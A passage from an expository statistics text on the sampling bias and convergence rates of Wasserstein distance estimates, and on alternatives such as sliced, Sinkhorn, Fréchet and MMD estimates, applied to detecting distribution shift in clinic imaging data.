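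W2 can have a larger baseline than W1 in low dimensions, because it responds more strongly when a small share of the probability moves a long way. Suppose half of a clinic's images come from each of two scanners, and the two groups are far apart. By chance, the share from the first scanner differs between two samples of n images by an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/2). W2 grows with the square root of that amount, so it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). This is the worst-case rate for W2 in fewer than four dimensions, and above four dimensions the worst-case rate is again n^(−1/d).

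### The upper bound: matching cube by cube

Chewi and colleagues prove the upper bound by constructing a transport plan between P and the sample and calculating the average distance it moves mass. The plan need not be optimal, because this distance is at least W1 for any plan.

Halving the unit cube along every axis gives 2^d smaller cubes, and each of these is divided in the same way, several times over. The transport plan starts with the smallest cubes. Within each one, it matches as much of the sample's probability with P's as it can, and this probability travels at most the diagonal of a small cube. Some is left over because some cubes hold more of the sample than P would put there, and others hold less. The plan then matches as much of the remainder as possible within the next larger cubes, and continues in this way up to the whole cube.

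The cost at each scale is roughly the size of the cubes multiplied by the probability that the plan moves at that scale. After j rounds of cutting, the cubes have side 2^(−j) and there are 2^(dj) of them. If P gives a cube probability q, the sample's share in it is off by about √(q/n). Summed over K cubes, these errors come to at most √(K/n) on average. Apart from constants and the factor √d, the cost at scale j is therefore at most

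2^(−j) · √(2^(dj)/n) = 2^(j(d/2 − 1)) / √n

Each further round of cutting halves the distance but multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by 2^(d/2), so whether the product of the two grows or shrinks depends on d.

In one dimension, each finer scale contributes about 0.71 times as much as the one before, so the coarsest scales contribute most of the total, which is proportional to 1/√n. In two dimensions, every scale contributes the same amount and the number of scales grows like log n, so the total is proportional to (log n)/√n. This is slightly too large. Chewi and colleagues use a different argument, based on Fourier series, to get the correct rate of (log n/n)^(1/2).

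In three or more dimensions, the finer scales add more to the transport cost than the coarse ones. The plan should stop dividing the cubes when there are about as many cubes as sample points, because nearly all smaller cubes would be empty. The cubes then have side n^(−1/d), which determines the total transport cost.

In 10 dimensions, the first round of cutting already makes 1,024 cubes, so a window of 500 images leaves at least 524 of them empty. If P is uniform, more than half of its probability lies in those empty cubes.

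### The lower bound: the nearest sample point

For a uniform distribution on the cube, no transport plan can do much better than the upper bound, because each piece of probability mass must move at least as far as its nearest sample point.

Chewi and colleagues turn this into a proof with the dual form. The distance from x to the nearest sample point is a 1-Lipschitz function of x. It is zero at every sample point, so its average over the sample is zero, and W1 is at least its average over P. To show this average is large, they divide the cube into 2n equal cubes. At least n of these contain no sample point, and any x near the middle of an empty one is a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the sample.

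In 10 dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume 2.55r¹⁰. Balls of radius 0.4 centered on 500 sample points therefore have a total volume of 0.13, so at least 87% of the unit cube is more than 0.4 away from every sample point. Repeating this calculation for all radii shows that the average distance from a point in the cube to the nearest sample point is at least 0.44. This bound holds for any arrangement of the sample points, even the most evenly spread.

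The same limit applies when comparing two samples. Under no shift, each reference image is a random draw from P, and its probability mass must move at least as far as the nearest image in the window. With a window of 500, the baseline is therefore at least 0.44, even if the reference sample contains a billion images. By comparison, a shift that raises each of the 10 features by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, has a true W1 of 0.05 × √10, or 0.16.

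### Agreement between repeated runs

In high dimensions, repeated Wasserstein estimates agree closely with one another but are all too high. Repeating the measurement, which normally reveals random error, therefore does not reveal the Wasserstein baseline.

The estimate varies little from sample to sample because no single input has much influence on it. If D is the largest distance between any two possible inputs, replacing one of the n images in the window changes W1 by at most D/n. A standard inequality for functions with this property limits the standard deviation of the estimate to (D/2)√(1/m + 1/n), in any number of dimensions. In the 10-dimensional unit cube, D is √10. With 10,000 uniform points in each sample, the standard deviation is at most about 0.022, while the average estimate is at least 0.33 by the ball calculation, so the true distance of zero is at least 14 standard deviations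 below the average.

As the sample size n grows, the bias becomes larger relative to the standard deviation, because the standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the bias only like n^(−1/10). With a million points in each sample, the average estimate is at least 0.21 and the standard deviation is at most 0.0022, so the average is more than 90 standard deviations above zero.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that if no two inputs are more than 1 apart, the W1 between a sample of n inputs and its distribution exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For n = 500 and t = 0.1, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, extend such bounds to distributions with no maximum distance between inputs,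 including Gaussians.

Getting nearly the same distance from ten pairs of samples does not show that the estimate is accurate. An error bar based on the spread of the ten values would exclude the true distance. The agreement is still useful because it means the baseline is stable and therefore easy to measure. An operator can measure it by comparing two batches known to come from P, then subtract it or set an alarm threshold above it.

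### When P and Q are far apart

The slow rate applies in full when P and Q are equal or close, but for W2 the error is much smaller when they are far apart.

Sampling error inflates the W2 estimate less when the true distance is larger. For a shift in the mean, the squared W2 estimate averages b + δ², where δ is the true distance and b is the average squared estimate with no shift. The W2 estimate is therefore about √(b + δ²). If b is 0.25, the estimate with no shift is about 0.5, all of it error. With δ = 2, the estimate is √4.25, or about 2.06, and the error is only 0.06. For large shifts, the error is approximately b/(2δ), so it is proportional to b instead of √b. For a fixed δ, it therefore shrinks with b, like n^(−2/d), where n is the sample size and d is the dimension.

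*Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues, 2020) proves this rate for any two distributions on a bounded region in more than four dimensions, as long as W2(P,Q) stays above a fixed positive level. In the paper's five-dimensional simulations, the error in W2 fell like n^(−1/5) when P and Q were equal, and like n^(−2/5) when their means differed by 1 in every dimension. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 37% at the first rate and by 60% at the second.

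Manole and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs*, extended the result to other cost functions and to unbounded data. They attribute the improvement to the smoothness of the cost. The squared distance is smooth everywhere, but the unsquared distance used in W1 has a kink at zero, and their bound for W1 stays at n^(−1/d) however far apart P and Q are.

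The faster rate is of limited use for monitoring. It applies to shifts that are large compared with the baseline, which an operator would probably notice anyway. Even at this rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes 32 times as much data.

### Intrinsic dimension

A mammogram with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. If the rate were n^(−1/1,000,000), increasing n from one mammogram to a million would reduce it only from 1 to 0.99999. But real images do not fill that space. Nearly every point in it looks like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to have similar values.

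Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data. This dimension is s if the number of balls of diameter ε needed to cover the data grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the number for data on a curve and quadruples it for data on a surface, even when the surface bends through a thousand dimensions. For s above 2, W1 between a sample of n points and its distribution shrinks at about the rate n^(−1/s). The cube-by-cube proof suggests why. Cubes that contain none of P's probability never contain any of the sample, so no probability has to be moved into or out of them. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) removes this work's restriction to bounded data.

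Real data also contain noise in every dimension, and even a curve with a little noise added has the full dimension d. Weed and Bach prove that the noise does not matter until the sample is large. If the data have a total extent of 1 and lie within a distance ε of a set with intrinsic dimension s, the rate stays at n^(−1/s) until n reaches about (3ε)^(−s). With s = 5 and ε = 0.02, that is about 1.3 million inputs. In smaller samples, the points are too far apart for the noise to change the distances between them much.

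Clustered data behave similarly. If every input lies in one of 10 clusters of radius 0.01, W1 shrinks like n^(−1/2) up to about 25,000 inputs, because most of the error comes from differences between each cluster's share of the sample and its true share. Beyond that, error within the clusters dominates and W1 shrinks more slowly. A rate that an operator measures on a few thousand images may therefore be too optimistic for a few million.

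An operator can estimate the effective dimension from the reference data by computing the baseline at two sample sizes. Suppose W1 between two batches from P is 0.40 with 250 images per batch and 0.30 with 1,000. Quadrupling the batch size multiplies the baseline by 0.75, and setting 4^(−1/s) = 0.75 gives s = 4.8, so the data behave as if they had about five dimensions at these sample sizes. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) also estimates the intrinsic dimension from data and uses it to calibrate a bias correction.

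If P and Q have different intrinsic dimensions, the smaller one determines how fast the Wasserstein estimate converges, according to *Convergence of Empirical Optimal Transport in Unbounded Settings* (2023). For instance, if a broken scanner produced only a handful of distinct images, the distance from ordinary mammograms to these would be fairly easy to estimate. Convergence is no faster for the no-shift baseline, where both distributions have the same dimension.

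The intrinsic dimension also has to be very small to help. If s is 20, halving the baseline still takes about a million times as much data.

### No estimator does much better in general

Niles-Weed and Rigollet proved that the plug-in estimate's slow rate comes mostly from the difficulty of the problem rather than from the method. In more than two dimensions for W1, or more than four for W2, any estimator has an average error of at least order (n log n)^(−1/d) for some pair of distributions on the unit cube. Ignoring constants, that is 0.41 for d = 10 and n = 1,000, compared with 0.50 for the plug-in rate. They note that Liang independently obtained a slightly weaker result for W1.

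The proof uses a problem known to be hard: telling from samples whether the total variation between two distributions is large or small. Suppose P and Q put all their probability, in different amounts, on a grid of about n log n points in the cube, with neighbouring points roughly (n log n)^(−1/d) apart. Any probability that has to move must travel at least one grid spacing, so W1 is at least the spacing multiplied by the total variation between P and Q. With only n samples from each distribution, many grid points never appear in the data, and no method can reliably tell whether the total variation is large or small. An estimator of W1 much more accurate than the grid spacing would make it possible to tell.

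This minimax result concerns each estimator's worst case, so it does not rule out faster estimation for the distributions found in hospital data. Papp and Sherlock conclude that searching for a faster estimator that works for all continuous distributions would be futile, and they correct the plug-in estimate instead. Methods that converge faster either assume more, for example that the densities are smooth or that P and Q differ in only a few directions, or replace the Wasserstein distance with a related one.

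### Why a test based on W1 is weak

The simplest way to test for a shift with W1 is to raise an alarm when the plug-in estimate exceeds a threshold. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold must be above the baseline, which is of order n^(−1/d). Chewi and colleagues conclude that the test is reliable only for shifts with a true W1 well above n^(−1/d), and that Wasserstein distances are unsuitable for statistical work even in moderate dimensions. They add that another test, not based on the plug-in W1, can detect shifts of order n^(−2/d) when one distribution is known exactly.

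They explain that W1 responds to too many kinds of difference at once. The class of 1-Lipschitz functions is so large that some function in it always fits the chance differences between two finite samples. One can measure the size of the class by counting how many functions it takes to approximate every function in it to within ε. The logarithm of that number grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the dimension of the data. Halving ε therefore doubles the logarithm in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten.

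A narrower test that compares only the sample means can detect a shift that barely changes the W2 estimate. With standard Gaussian data in 10 dimensions and 500 inputs in each sample, the sample means are about 0.2 apart by chance. If the true mean moves by 0.4, a test with a false alarm rate of 5% detects the change more than 99% of the time. The same shift adds only 0.16 to the average squared W2. If squared W2 averages 5 without a shift, this raises the distance from 2.24 to 2.27.

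Chewi and colleagues' verdict is a little too harsh for shifts as simple as this one, because they ask for a guarantee that covers every possible shift of a given size. The estimate scatters so little that a threshold just above the measured baseline can sometimes detect a rise much smaller than the baseline. But the operator cannot count on this for shifts of other shapes, such as small local rearrangements of the data, which may barely change the estimate.

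The comparison of means misses any change that leaves the means the same. If each feature changed from a Gaussian distribution to one that takes only the values −1 and 1, with equal probability, W1 would detect the change with enough samples, but a test of the means never would.

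## Corrections and variants of the Wasserstein distance that need fewer samples

In high dimensions, the Wasserstein estimate is large even when there is no shift, but this baseline is stable, so an operator can measure it and subtract it. The operator can instead replace the Wasserstein distance with a quantity that can be estimated more accurately from finite samples. Every such replacement is less sensitive to some kinds of difference between P and Q, so the choice depends on which differences the operator can accept missing.

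In the Gaussian example above, P is a standard Gaussian in 10 dimensions, each sample has 500 inputs, and the shift moves the mean by 0.4. If the squared W2 between the samples averages 5 without the shift, it averages 5.16 with it.

### Subtracting the baseline

Papp and Sherlock, whose paper took the title *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* in its 2025 version, use three samples of equal size: the window and two separate batches, A and B, from P. Their estimate of the squared distance is

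U = W2²(window, A) − W2²(B, A)

A reference sample of 1,200 cases is large enough for two batches of 500. If P and Q are equal, the window and B are interchangeable, so U averages zero.

U is also correct on average when Q is P shifted by δ. The shift adds ‖δ‖² to the average squared distance between the samples, and the baseline cancels. In the test case, U averages exactly 0.16.

For other shifts, the sign of the error depends on which distribution is more spread out. Papp and Sherlock prove that U is on average at least W2²(P,Q) if the optimal transport map from Q to P never moves two points further apart. For Gaussians, this means that Q varies at least as much as P in every direction. If instead the map from P to Q has this property, U is on average at most W2²(P,Q).

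The upper bound U can be far above the true squared distance when the change is small. With one input per sample and equal means, the average of U is the total variance of Q minus that of P. If P and Q are Gaussian and Q's standard deviation is 5% larger in every dimension, this average is 41 times the true squared distance.

The opposite case, in which the data become less varied, is more dangerous for a monitor. This may happen to a clinic's images if it stops seeing one group of patients, and the window can lie closer to the reference sample than a second reference batch would. For a Gaussian in 10 dimensions whose standard deviation falls by 10%, the one-input version of U averages −1.9, while the true squared distance is 0.1. An alarm that responds only to high values would miss this shift. Papp and Sherlock advise against taking the absolute value of U, because a negative result is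 a useful warning.

If Q varies more than P in some directions and less in others, neither guarantee applies. Papp and Sherlock give a two-dimensional example in which P has variance 1 in both directions and Q has variances of 2 and 1/4. The true squared distance is 0.42. With one input per sample, subtracting P's baseline gives 0.25 on average, and subtracting Q's gives −0.25.

They expect that operators will usually be unable to verify the condition on the transport map, but their simulations suggest that a weaker condition may be enough. In these simulations, P's variances alternated between 1 and 4 across dimensions, while Q had the same variance in every dimension. U began to overestimate the squared distance when Q's variance passed about 2.5, the point where the two total variances are equal. Operators can at least compare the total variances of P and Q.

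Subtracting the distances without squaring them needs no such condition. The average of W2(window, A) − W2(B, A) never exceeds W2(P,Q) in absolute value. To prove this, we can draw the inputs of the window and B in pairs from the optimal plan between P and Q. The pairing doesn't change the average of either term, because neither term involves both the window and B. By the triangle inequality, the two terms differ by at most W2(window, B), which averages at most W2(P,Q) for paired samples. The same argument works for W1.

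The difference greatly underestimates the true distance. In the test case it is about √5.16 − √5, or 0.036, which is 9% of the true distance of 0.4. An operator who finds a clearly positive average difference can conclude that the shift is at least that large, but can't tell how much larger.

Both estimates still vary from sample to sample. In the test case, chance variation in the sample means along the direction of the shift alone gives U a standard deviation of 0.05, against a true value of 0.16. Other chance differences between the samples add to this variation. Papp and Sherlock estimate the total variance with the jackknife, which recalculates U with each input left out in turn and infers the variance from how much the results differ. This gives a confidence interval when P and Q differ, but they found no central limit theorem that would justify a Gaussian interval when P and Q are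 equal. In general, U converges no faster than the plug-in estimate.

### The sliced distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids high dimensions by projecting the data onto lines. For a direction θ, a vector of length 1, each input x becomes the single number θ·x. The squared sliced distance is the average over all directions of the squared one-dimensional distance:

SW2²(P,Q) = average over θ of W2²(θ·X, θ·Y)

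The corresponding version of W1 averages unsquared distances. Both versions measure how different P and Q look along a typical direction. The sliced distance is zero only if P = Q, so any shift makes it positive. According to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), a sequence of distributions approaches P in sliced distance exactly when it converges weakly to P, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under P.

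The sliced distance has a one-dimensional baseline because each projection is one-dimensional. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds for log-concave distributions, a class that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on a cube. If P is log-concave, the average sliced W1 between a sample and P is at most a constant times σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. For W2, the bound has an extra factor of √(log n). The number of dimensions appears in neither bound. For the standard Gaussian and 500 inputs per sample, the baseline of SW2² is about 0.012 in both 10 and 1,000 dimensions.

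Unfortunately, the signal from a shift in the mean depends on the dimension. After projection, the mean moves by θ·δ. The squares of δ's components along d perpendicular directions add up to ‖δ‖², and by symmetry each direction contributes the same amount on average, so

SW2² = ‖δ‖²/d

In 10 dimensions, a shift of 0.4 contributes 0.016, which more than doubles the baseline. In 1,000 dimensions, the same shift contributes 0.00016, just over a hundredth of the baseline.

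This comparison makes the sliced distance look slightly worse than it is, because averaging over directions also reduces the noise. Without a shift, the part of the estimate that comes from the sample means has a standard deviation of (2/n)√(2/d). A shift of 0.4 raises this part by about nine of these standard deviations in 10 dimensions and 0.9 in 1,000. The signal-to-noise ratio for this part therefore falls like 1/√d, more slowly than the signal itself.

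The sliced distance is also insensitive to fine rearrangements of the data. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a uniform distribution on a cube with a grid of points at the centres of equal smaller cubes. In 10 dimensions, with three grid points along each side of a cube of side 2, every piece of probability has to move to its nearest grid point, and W1 is about 0.60. But the sliced distance is only about 0.03, because along most directions the 59,049 grid points are spread almost as evenly as the uniform distribution. The sliced distance has such a small baseline because a finite sample differs from P in much the same way as the grid differs from the cube, and a real shift of this kind would be equally hard to detect.

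To estimate the sliced Wasserstein distance, one draws L random directions, computes a one-dimensional distance along each by sorting the projected samples, and averages the results. Nietert and colleagues show that the error from using a limited number of directions can shrink as the dimension grows. But for a shift in the mean, the distance itself shrinks just as fast, so the relative error with 100 directions stays at about 12% to 14%.

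*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) turns the sliced distance into a permutation test, which sets its threshold by randomly reassigning inputs to the two samples. Tran and Schreuder prove that on bounded data the test detects any shift whose sliced distance is well above n^(−1/2), and that no test can improve on this rate. A shift of the mean by δ has a sliced W2 of ‖δ‖/√d, so the guarantee covers it only if ‖δ‖ is well above √(d/n). With 500 inputs, √(d/n) is 0.14 in 10 dimensions and 1.4 in 1,000 dimensions. The test sorts the data once per direction and reuses the order for every reshuffle. With as many directions as inputs, its running time grows roughly with the square of the sample size, like that of an MMD test. In the paper's experiments, it performed consistently well without the tuning that a kernel needs.

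These results assume independent inputs, but consecutive images from a clinic may not be independent. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) also looks for rates that do not depend on the dimension, but for Markov processes, in which each observation depends on the one before.

Slicing also reduces the error caused by corrupted inputs. Nietert and colleagues show that when a fraction ε of the inputs is corrupted arbitrarily and the rest have bounded variance in every direction, the best achievable worst-case error is of order √ε for the sliced W1, compared with √(dε) for the ordinary W1.

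### Searching for the direction of change

The max-sliced distance uses the direction in which P and Q differ most, instead of averaging over all directions. A shift δ in the mean then keeps its full size, because the direction of δ is one of those considered.

The search also finds the direction in which two samples differ most by chance. Even without a shift, the sample means differ, and the squared max-sliced W2 is at least the squared distance between them. For standard Gaussian data, that squared distance averages 2d/n, or 0.04 in the test case, and the shift adds 0.16. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared max-sliced W2 averages at least 4 without a shift, so a shift of 0.4 is again hard to detect. Nietert and colleagues' bound for the max-sliced W1 grows like √(k log n/n), where k is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy.

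When a shift affects several features together, one direction may not be enough. Niles-Weed and Rigollet study projections onto k dimensions under their spiked transport model, which assumes that P and Q differ only within an unknown k-dimensional subspace. Each input is the sum of a part inside the subspace, whose distribution may change in any way, and an independent part outside it, whose distribution stays the same. A new scanner would fit this model with k = 2 if it changed only the brightness and contrast of the images, and these were independent of the images' other features.

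Under this assumption, the largest Wasserstein distance between k-dimensional projections equals the full distance. It can't exceed the full distance because projecting two points never moves them further apart. Projecting onto the subspace attains the full distance, because an optimal plan within the subspace becomes a plan for the whole space if every input keeps its component outside the subspace. If these outside components change slightly, the two distances differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the components' old and new distributions.

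For W1 and k of at least 3, the estimate's error is of order

n^(−1/k) + √(d log n/n)

with constants that depend on k and on how widely the data spread. With k = 3, d = 100 and 10,000 inputs per sample, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.30, while the uncorrected rate n^(−1/d) gives 0.91. No estimator can avoid an error of order √(d/n), even if k = 1. If the shift is large enough, the search also recovers the subspace, so an operator learns which combination of features has changed.

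Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, obtain a test threshold that shrinks at about n^(−1/max(k,2)) and recommend a small k. Their threshold depends on d only through one term, which contains the average squared length of an input, and that length usually grows with d. In practice the threshold was too cautious, and they replaced it with one from 100 random reshuffles of the data.

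Unlike the sliced distance, these distances are hard to compute. The value for one direction is easy to calculate, but it can have many local peaks as the direction varies. Nietert and colleagues prove that a gradient method reaches a local solution in reasonable time, whereas the global search they considered takes time exponential in d. Niles-Weed and Rigollet give evidence that the difficulty is fundamental. They show that any algorithm that accesses the data only through averages of chosen functions, as many practical methods do, needs a number of queries exponential in d to estimate the distance accurately, even under the spiked model.

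Any direction gives a lower bound on the distance between the two samples, so a local solution does too. But the operator must run the same search on every reshuffled pair of samples, or the threshold will not reflect how well the search fits noise.

A straight projection can miss a shift with a curved shape. Wang, Boedihardjo and Xie (2024), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, illustrate this with points on two concentric circles, one circle for each sample. Along any line the two samples overlap heavily, but the distance from the centre separates them. The kernel max-sliced distance replaces the projection with a function f from the unit ball of a kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space:

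KMS(P,Q) = max W(f(X), f(Y)), over all f in the space with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

On the circles, the method found a function that closely resembled the distance from the centre. MMD maximises over the same functions but compares only the averages of f(X) and f(Y), so the W1 version of the kernel max-sliced distance is never smaller than the MMD.

For a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, the sampling error is of order n^(−1/2) with W1 and n^(−1/4) with W2, whatever the dimension. But the constants are too large for a window of 500 inputs. With W2 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold that Wang and colleagues prove valid is at least 2.49 for that window, while the distance with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed √2. The alarm could not go off with fewer than about 4,800 inputs per sample, so an operator with a smaller window needs a permutation threshold.

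Computing the W2 version exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the sample size n. Wang and colleagues instead solve a relaxed problem, whose solution may combine several functions where the exact problem allows only one. For a fixed accuracy, the time this takes grows roughly with n².

### Entropic transport and the Sinkhorn divergence

Entropic transport adds a penalty to the cost of a plan. If π is a coupling of P and Q, let KL(π) be its KL divergence from the coupling in which X and Y are independent. The entropic cost is

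T(P,Q) = min (E‖X − Y‖² + λ KL(π)), over all couplings π

The plan sends each input to a few nearby destinations when the regularisation strength λ is small, and spreads it over all destinations in proportion to Q when λ is very large.

The penalty makes the problem easier to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with a table of exp(−‖x − y‖²/λ) for every pair of inputs. It rescales the rows so that each adds up to the right total, then the columns, and repeats until both have the right totals. A smaller λ usually requires more rounds.

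The entropic cost is not a distance, because T(P,P) is not zero. For a standard normal distribution and λ = 1, the cheapest plan from the distribution to itself makes X and Y correlate at only 0.78, and it costs 0.91. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts these self-distances:

S(P,Q) = T(P,Q) − ½T(P,P) − ½T(Q,Q)

As λ approaches 0, S approaches W2². As λ grows, X and Y become independent, and S approaches

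E‖X − Y‖² − ½E‖X − X′‖² − ½E‖Y − Y′‖² = ‖E X − E Y‖²

If the cost is the squared distance, S approaches the MMD² for the kernel k(x, y) = x·y as λ → ∞, which responds only to the means. For the six points used earlier, S goes from 6 at λ = 0 to 4 in this limit. If the cost is the unsquared distance, S goes from W1 to half the squared energy distance, an MMD² that detects every kind of shift.

So what the Sinkhorn divergence measures depends on λ. For a pure shift of the mean by δ, it equals ‖δ‖² for every λ, but it becomes less sensitive to other changes as λ grows. For example, if the standard deviation of a normal distribution rises from 1 to 2, W2² is 1, while S is 0.99 for λ = 1, 0.65 for λ = 10 and 0.09 for λ = 100.

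Chizat and colleagues show that for smooth densities, S differs from W2² by an amount of order λ². To come within ε of W2², S can therefore use a λ of order √ε, while the entropic cost without the self-distances needs a λ of order ε. For an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constants, λ can be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the larger λ makes the algorithm much faster.

The gain is mainly in computing time. With λ fixed, the sampling error of S shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, but when λ is small, the bound on that error includes a factor of about λ^(−d/2), which is 100,000 for λ = 0.1 in 10 dimensions. Reducing λ to bring S closer to W2² requires about as many samples as the plug-in estimate.

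The self-distances differ from the baseline that Papp and Sherlock subtract. T(P,P), estimated from data, compares a sample with itself, whereas their baseline compares two different samples from P. The self-distances correct the error from λ but not the sampling error. At λ = 0 they are zero, and S is the plug-in W2² with its whole baseline. Anyone who monitors shift with the Sinkhorn divergence therefore still has to measure the estimate's value when there is no shift.

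### Gaussian smoothing

Smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input from P and Q before the Wasserstein distance is computed. The noise blurs details finer than σ, so the smoothed distance measures how far apart P and Q are on coarser scales, but the noise does not shrink a shift in the mean.

As Papp and Sherlock mention, the smoothed distance has a plug-in estimate that converges at a rate independent of the dimension. The cube-by-cube argument from the previous section suggests why, and also what it costs. In three or more dimensions most of the sampling error of W1 comes from the finest cubes, and smoothing removes those with sides below σ. The remaining error is about

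σ^(1 − d/2) / √n

For the unit cube in 10 dimensions and σ = 0.1, this is 10,000/√n. Smoothing would help only above about 10¹⁰ inputs, when the sample is dense enough to show detail finer than σ. With σ = 0.5 it helps above about a thousand inputs, but that much noise blurs most of the detail in the cube.

The ordinary W1 is at least as large as the smoothed W1 and exceeds it by at most 2σ√d, since adding the noise moves each distribution by at most σ√d on average. For σ = 0.5 and d = 10, this margin equals the diagonal of the cube, so the smoothed distance gives no useful upper bound on W1. The smoothed distance is also awkward to compute, because the usual approach adds random noise to copies of each input and must then find an optimal plan between larger samples.

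A related method smooths less as the sample grows, so it still estimates the original distance. *Plugin estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2024) estimates the densities of P and Q from the samples and computes W2² between the two estimates. The error shrinks faster when the optimal transport map is smoother. If the densities are smooth enough, the estimate also obeys a central limit theorem centred on the true W2², which an operator needs for a confidence interval. The method takes more computation and relies on smoothness that is hard to check when the data have many dimensions.

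### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance applies the Gaussian formula for W2² to the means and covariances of the two samples, whether or not the data are Gaussian. It measures how much the means and covariances have changed. When the inputs are images represented by features from the Inception neural network, practitioners call it the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

It has a baseline too, because two samples from P never have exactly the same mean and covariance. The squared distance between the sample means averages the total variance times (1/m + 1/n). A covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and the errors in all of them add to the distance. For standard Gaussian data and samples much larger than d, the two contributions together are approximately

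(d + d(d + 1)/4) · (1/m + 1/n)

In the test case this is 0.15. The shift adds 0.16, which doubles the value, but raises the plug-in W2² by only 3%. This advantage comes from ignoring everything except means and covariances.

This baseline shrinks like 1/n in any dimension, unlike the Wasserstein baseline, but it grows with the square of d. To keep it at 0.15 in 100 dimensions, each sample would need 35,000 inputs instead of 500. The baseline is smaller when the features have very unequal variances, because directions with little variance add little to it.

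When both samples have size n, the bias is nearly proportional to 1/n, so an operator can estimate it by computing the squared distance at two sample sizes. In the test case with the shift, the squared distance averages 0.46 for samples of 250 and 0.31 for samples of 500. A straight line through these values, plotted against 1/n, reaches the true squared distance of 0.16 at 1/n = 0. This extrapolation doubles the second value and subtracts the first, which amplifies their noise, so the operator should average each value over many random subsamples.

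## Estimating maximum mean discrepancy: bias and variance

An operator needs extra batches from P to measure the Wasserstein estimate's no-shift baseline and correct for it. The MMD² estimate also has a baseline, but it comes from a few identifiable terms in the formula, and omitting those terms removes it exactly. The estimate still varies from sample to sample, and the rate at which this variation shrinks with sample size does not depend on the number of dimensions.

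### Two estimates of MMD²

Let x₁, …, x_m be the reference sample and y₁, …, y_n the window. The plug-in estimate replaces each of the three average similarities in MMD² with an average over all pairs:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs, where i = j within one sample:

MMD²_u = (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

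Of the m² ordered pairs in the reference sample, m are self-pairs, with an average similarity of E k(X, X). The others have an average of E k(X, X′), which is the quantity we want. The first term of MMD²_b therefore averages (1/m) E k(X, X) + (1 − 1/m) E k(X, X′). The same happens in the window, while the term between the samples has no self-pairs and is correct on average. The bias of the plug-in estimate is

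(1/m)(E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)) + (1/n)(E k(Y, Y) − E k(Y, Y′))

For dice, if the kernel is 1 for identical faces and 0 otherwise, then E k(X, X) = 1 and E k(X, X′) = Σpᵢ². The formula then gives the same two extra terms as the squared distance between histograms.

A Gaussian kernel equals 1 when a case is paired with itself and is positive for every other pair, so the bias is less than 1/m + 1/n in any number of dimensions. For 1,200 reference cases and a window of 500, this bound is 0.0028.

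In the earlier test case, a standard Gaussian in 10 dimensions with 500 inputs in each sample, the bias is 0.0018 at a bandwidth of 4, which is close to the typical distance between two inputs. If the mean moves by 0.4, the population MMD² is 0.0049, so the plug-in estimate rises from 0.0018 to 0.0067 on average. The same shift raised the plug-in W2² by only 3%.

For a Gaussian kernel, the unbiased estimate MMD²_u is the plug-in estimate minus the sum of (1 − A)/(m − 1) and (1 − B)/(n − 1), where A and B are the average similarities within the two samples, self-pairs included. This correction uses only the two samples and makes the estimate correct on average for every P and Q. Papp and Sherlock's correction for W2² needs a second batch from P and is exact only for some kinds of shift.

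### Negative estimates

In the six-point example, with {0, 1, 2} as the reference sample and {1, 2, 6} as the window, the plug-in estimate is 0.222. Leaving out the self-pairs lowers the average similarity within the reference sample from 0.633 to 0.449, and within the window from 0.468 to 0.202. The average similarity between the samples stays at 0.439, so the unbiased estimate is about −0.227.

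The unbiased estimate MMD²_u must sometimes be negative, even though the squared distance it estimates cannot be. If P = Q, the true value is zero, so the estimates must average zero, and some must be negative unless all of them are zero. Replacing negative values with zero brings back part of the upward bias. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD²_u never falls below −1/(m − 1) − 1/(n − 1), so the negative values are small with hundreds of inputs.

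A monitor should report MMD²_u rather than its square root. A negative value has no real square root, and taking the root of a small positive value exaggerates noise. In the test case, a reading of 0.00057 is ordinary scatter when there is no shift. It is about a ninth of the true MMD² for a shift of 0.4, but its square root, 0.024, is a third of the corresponding MMD, 0.070.

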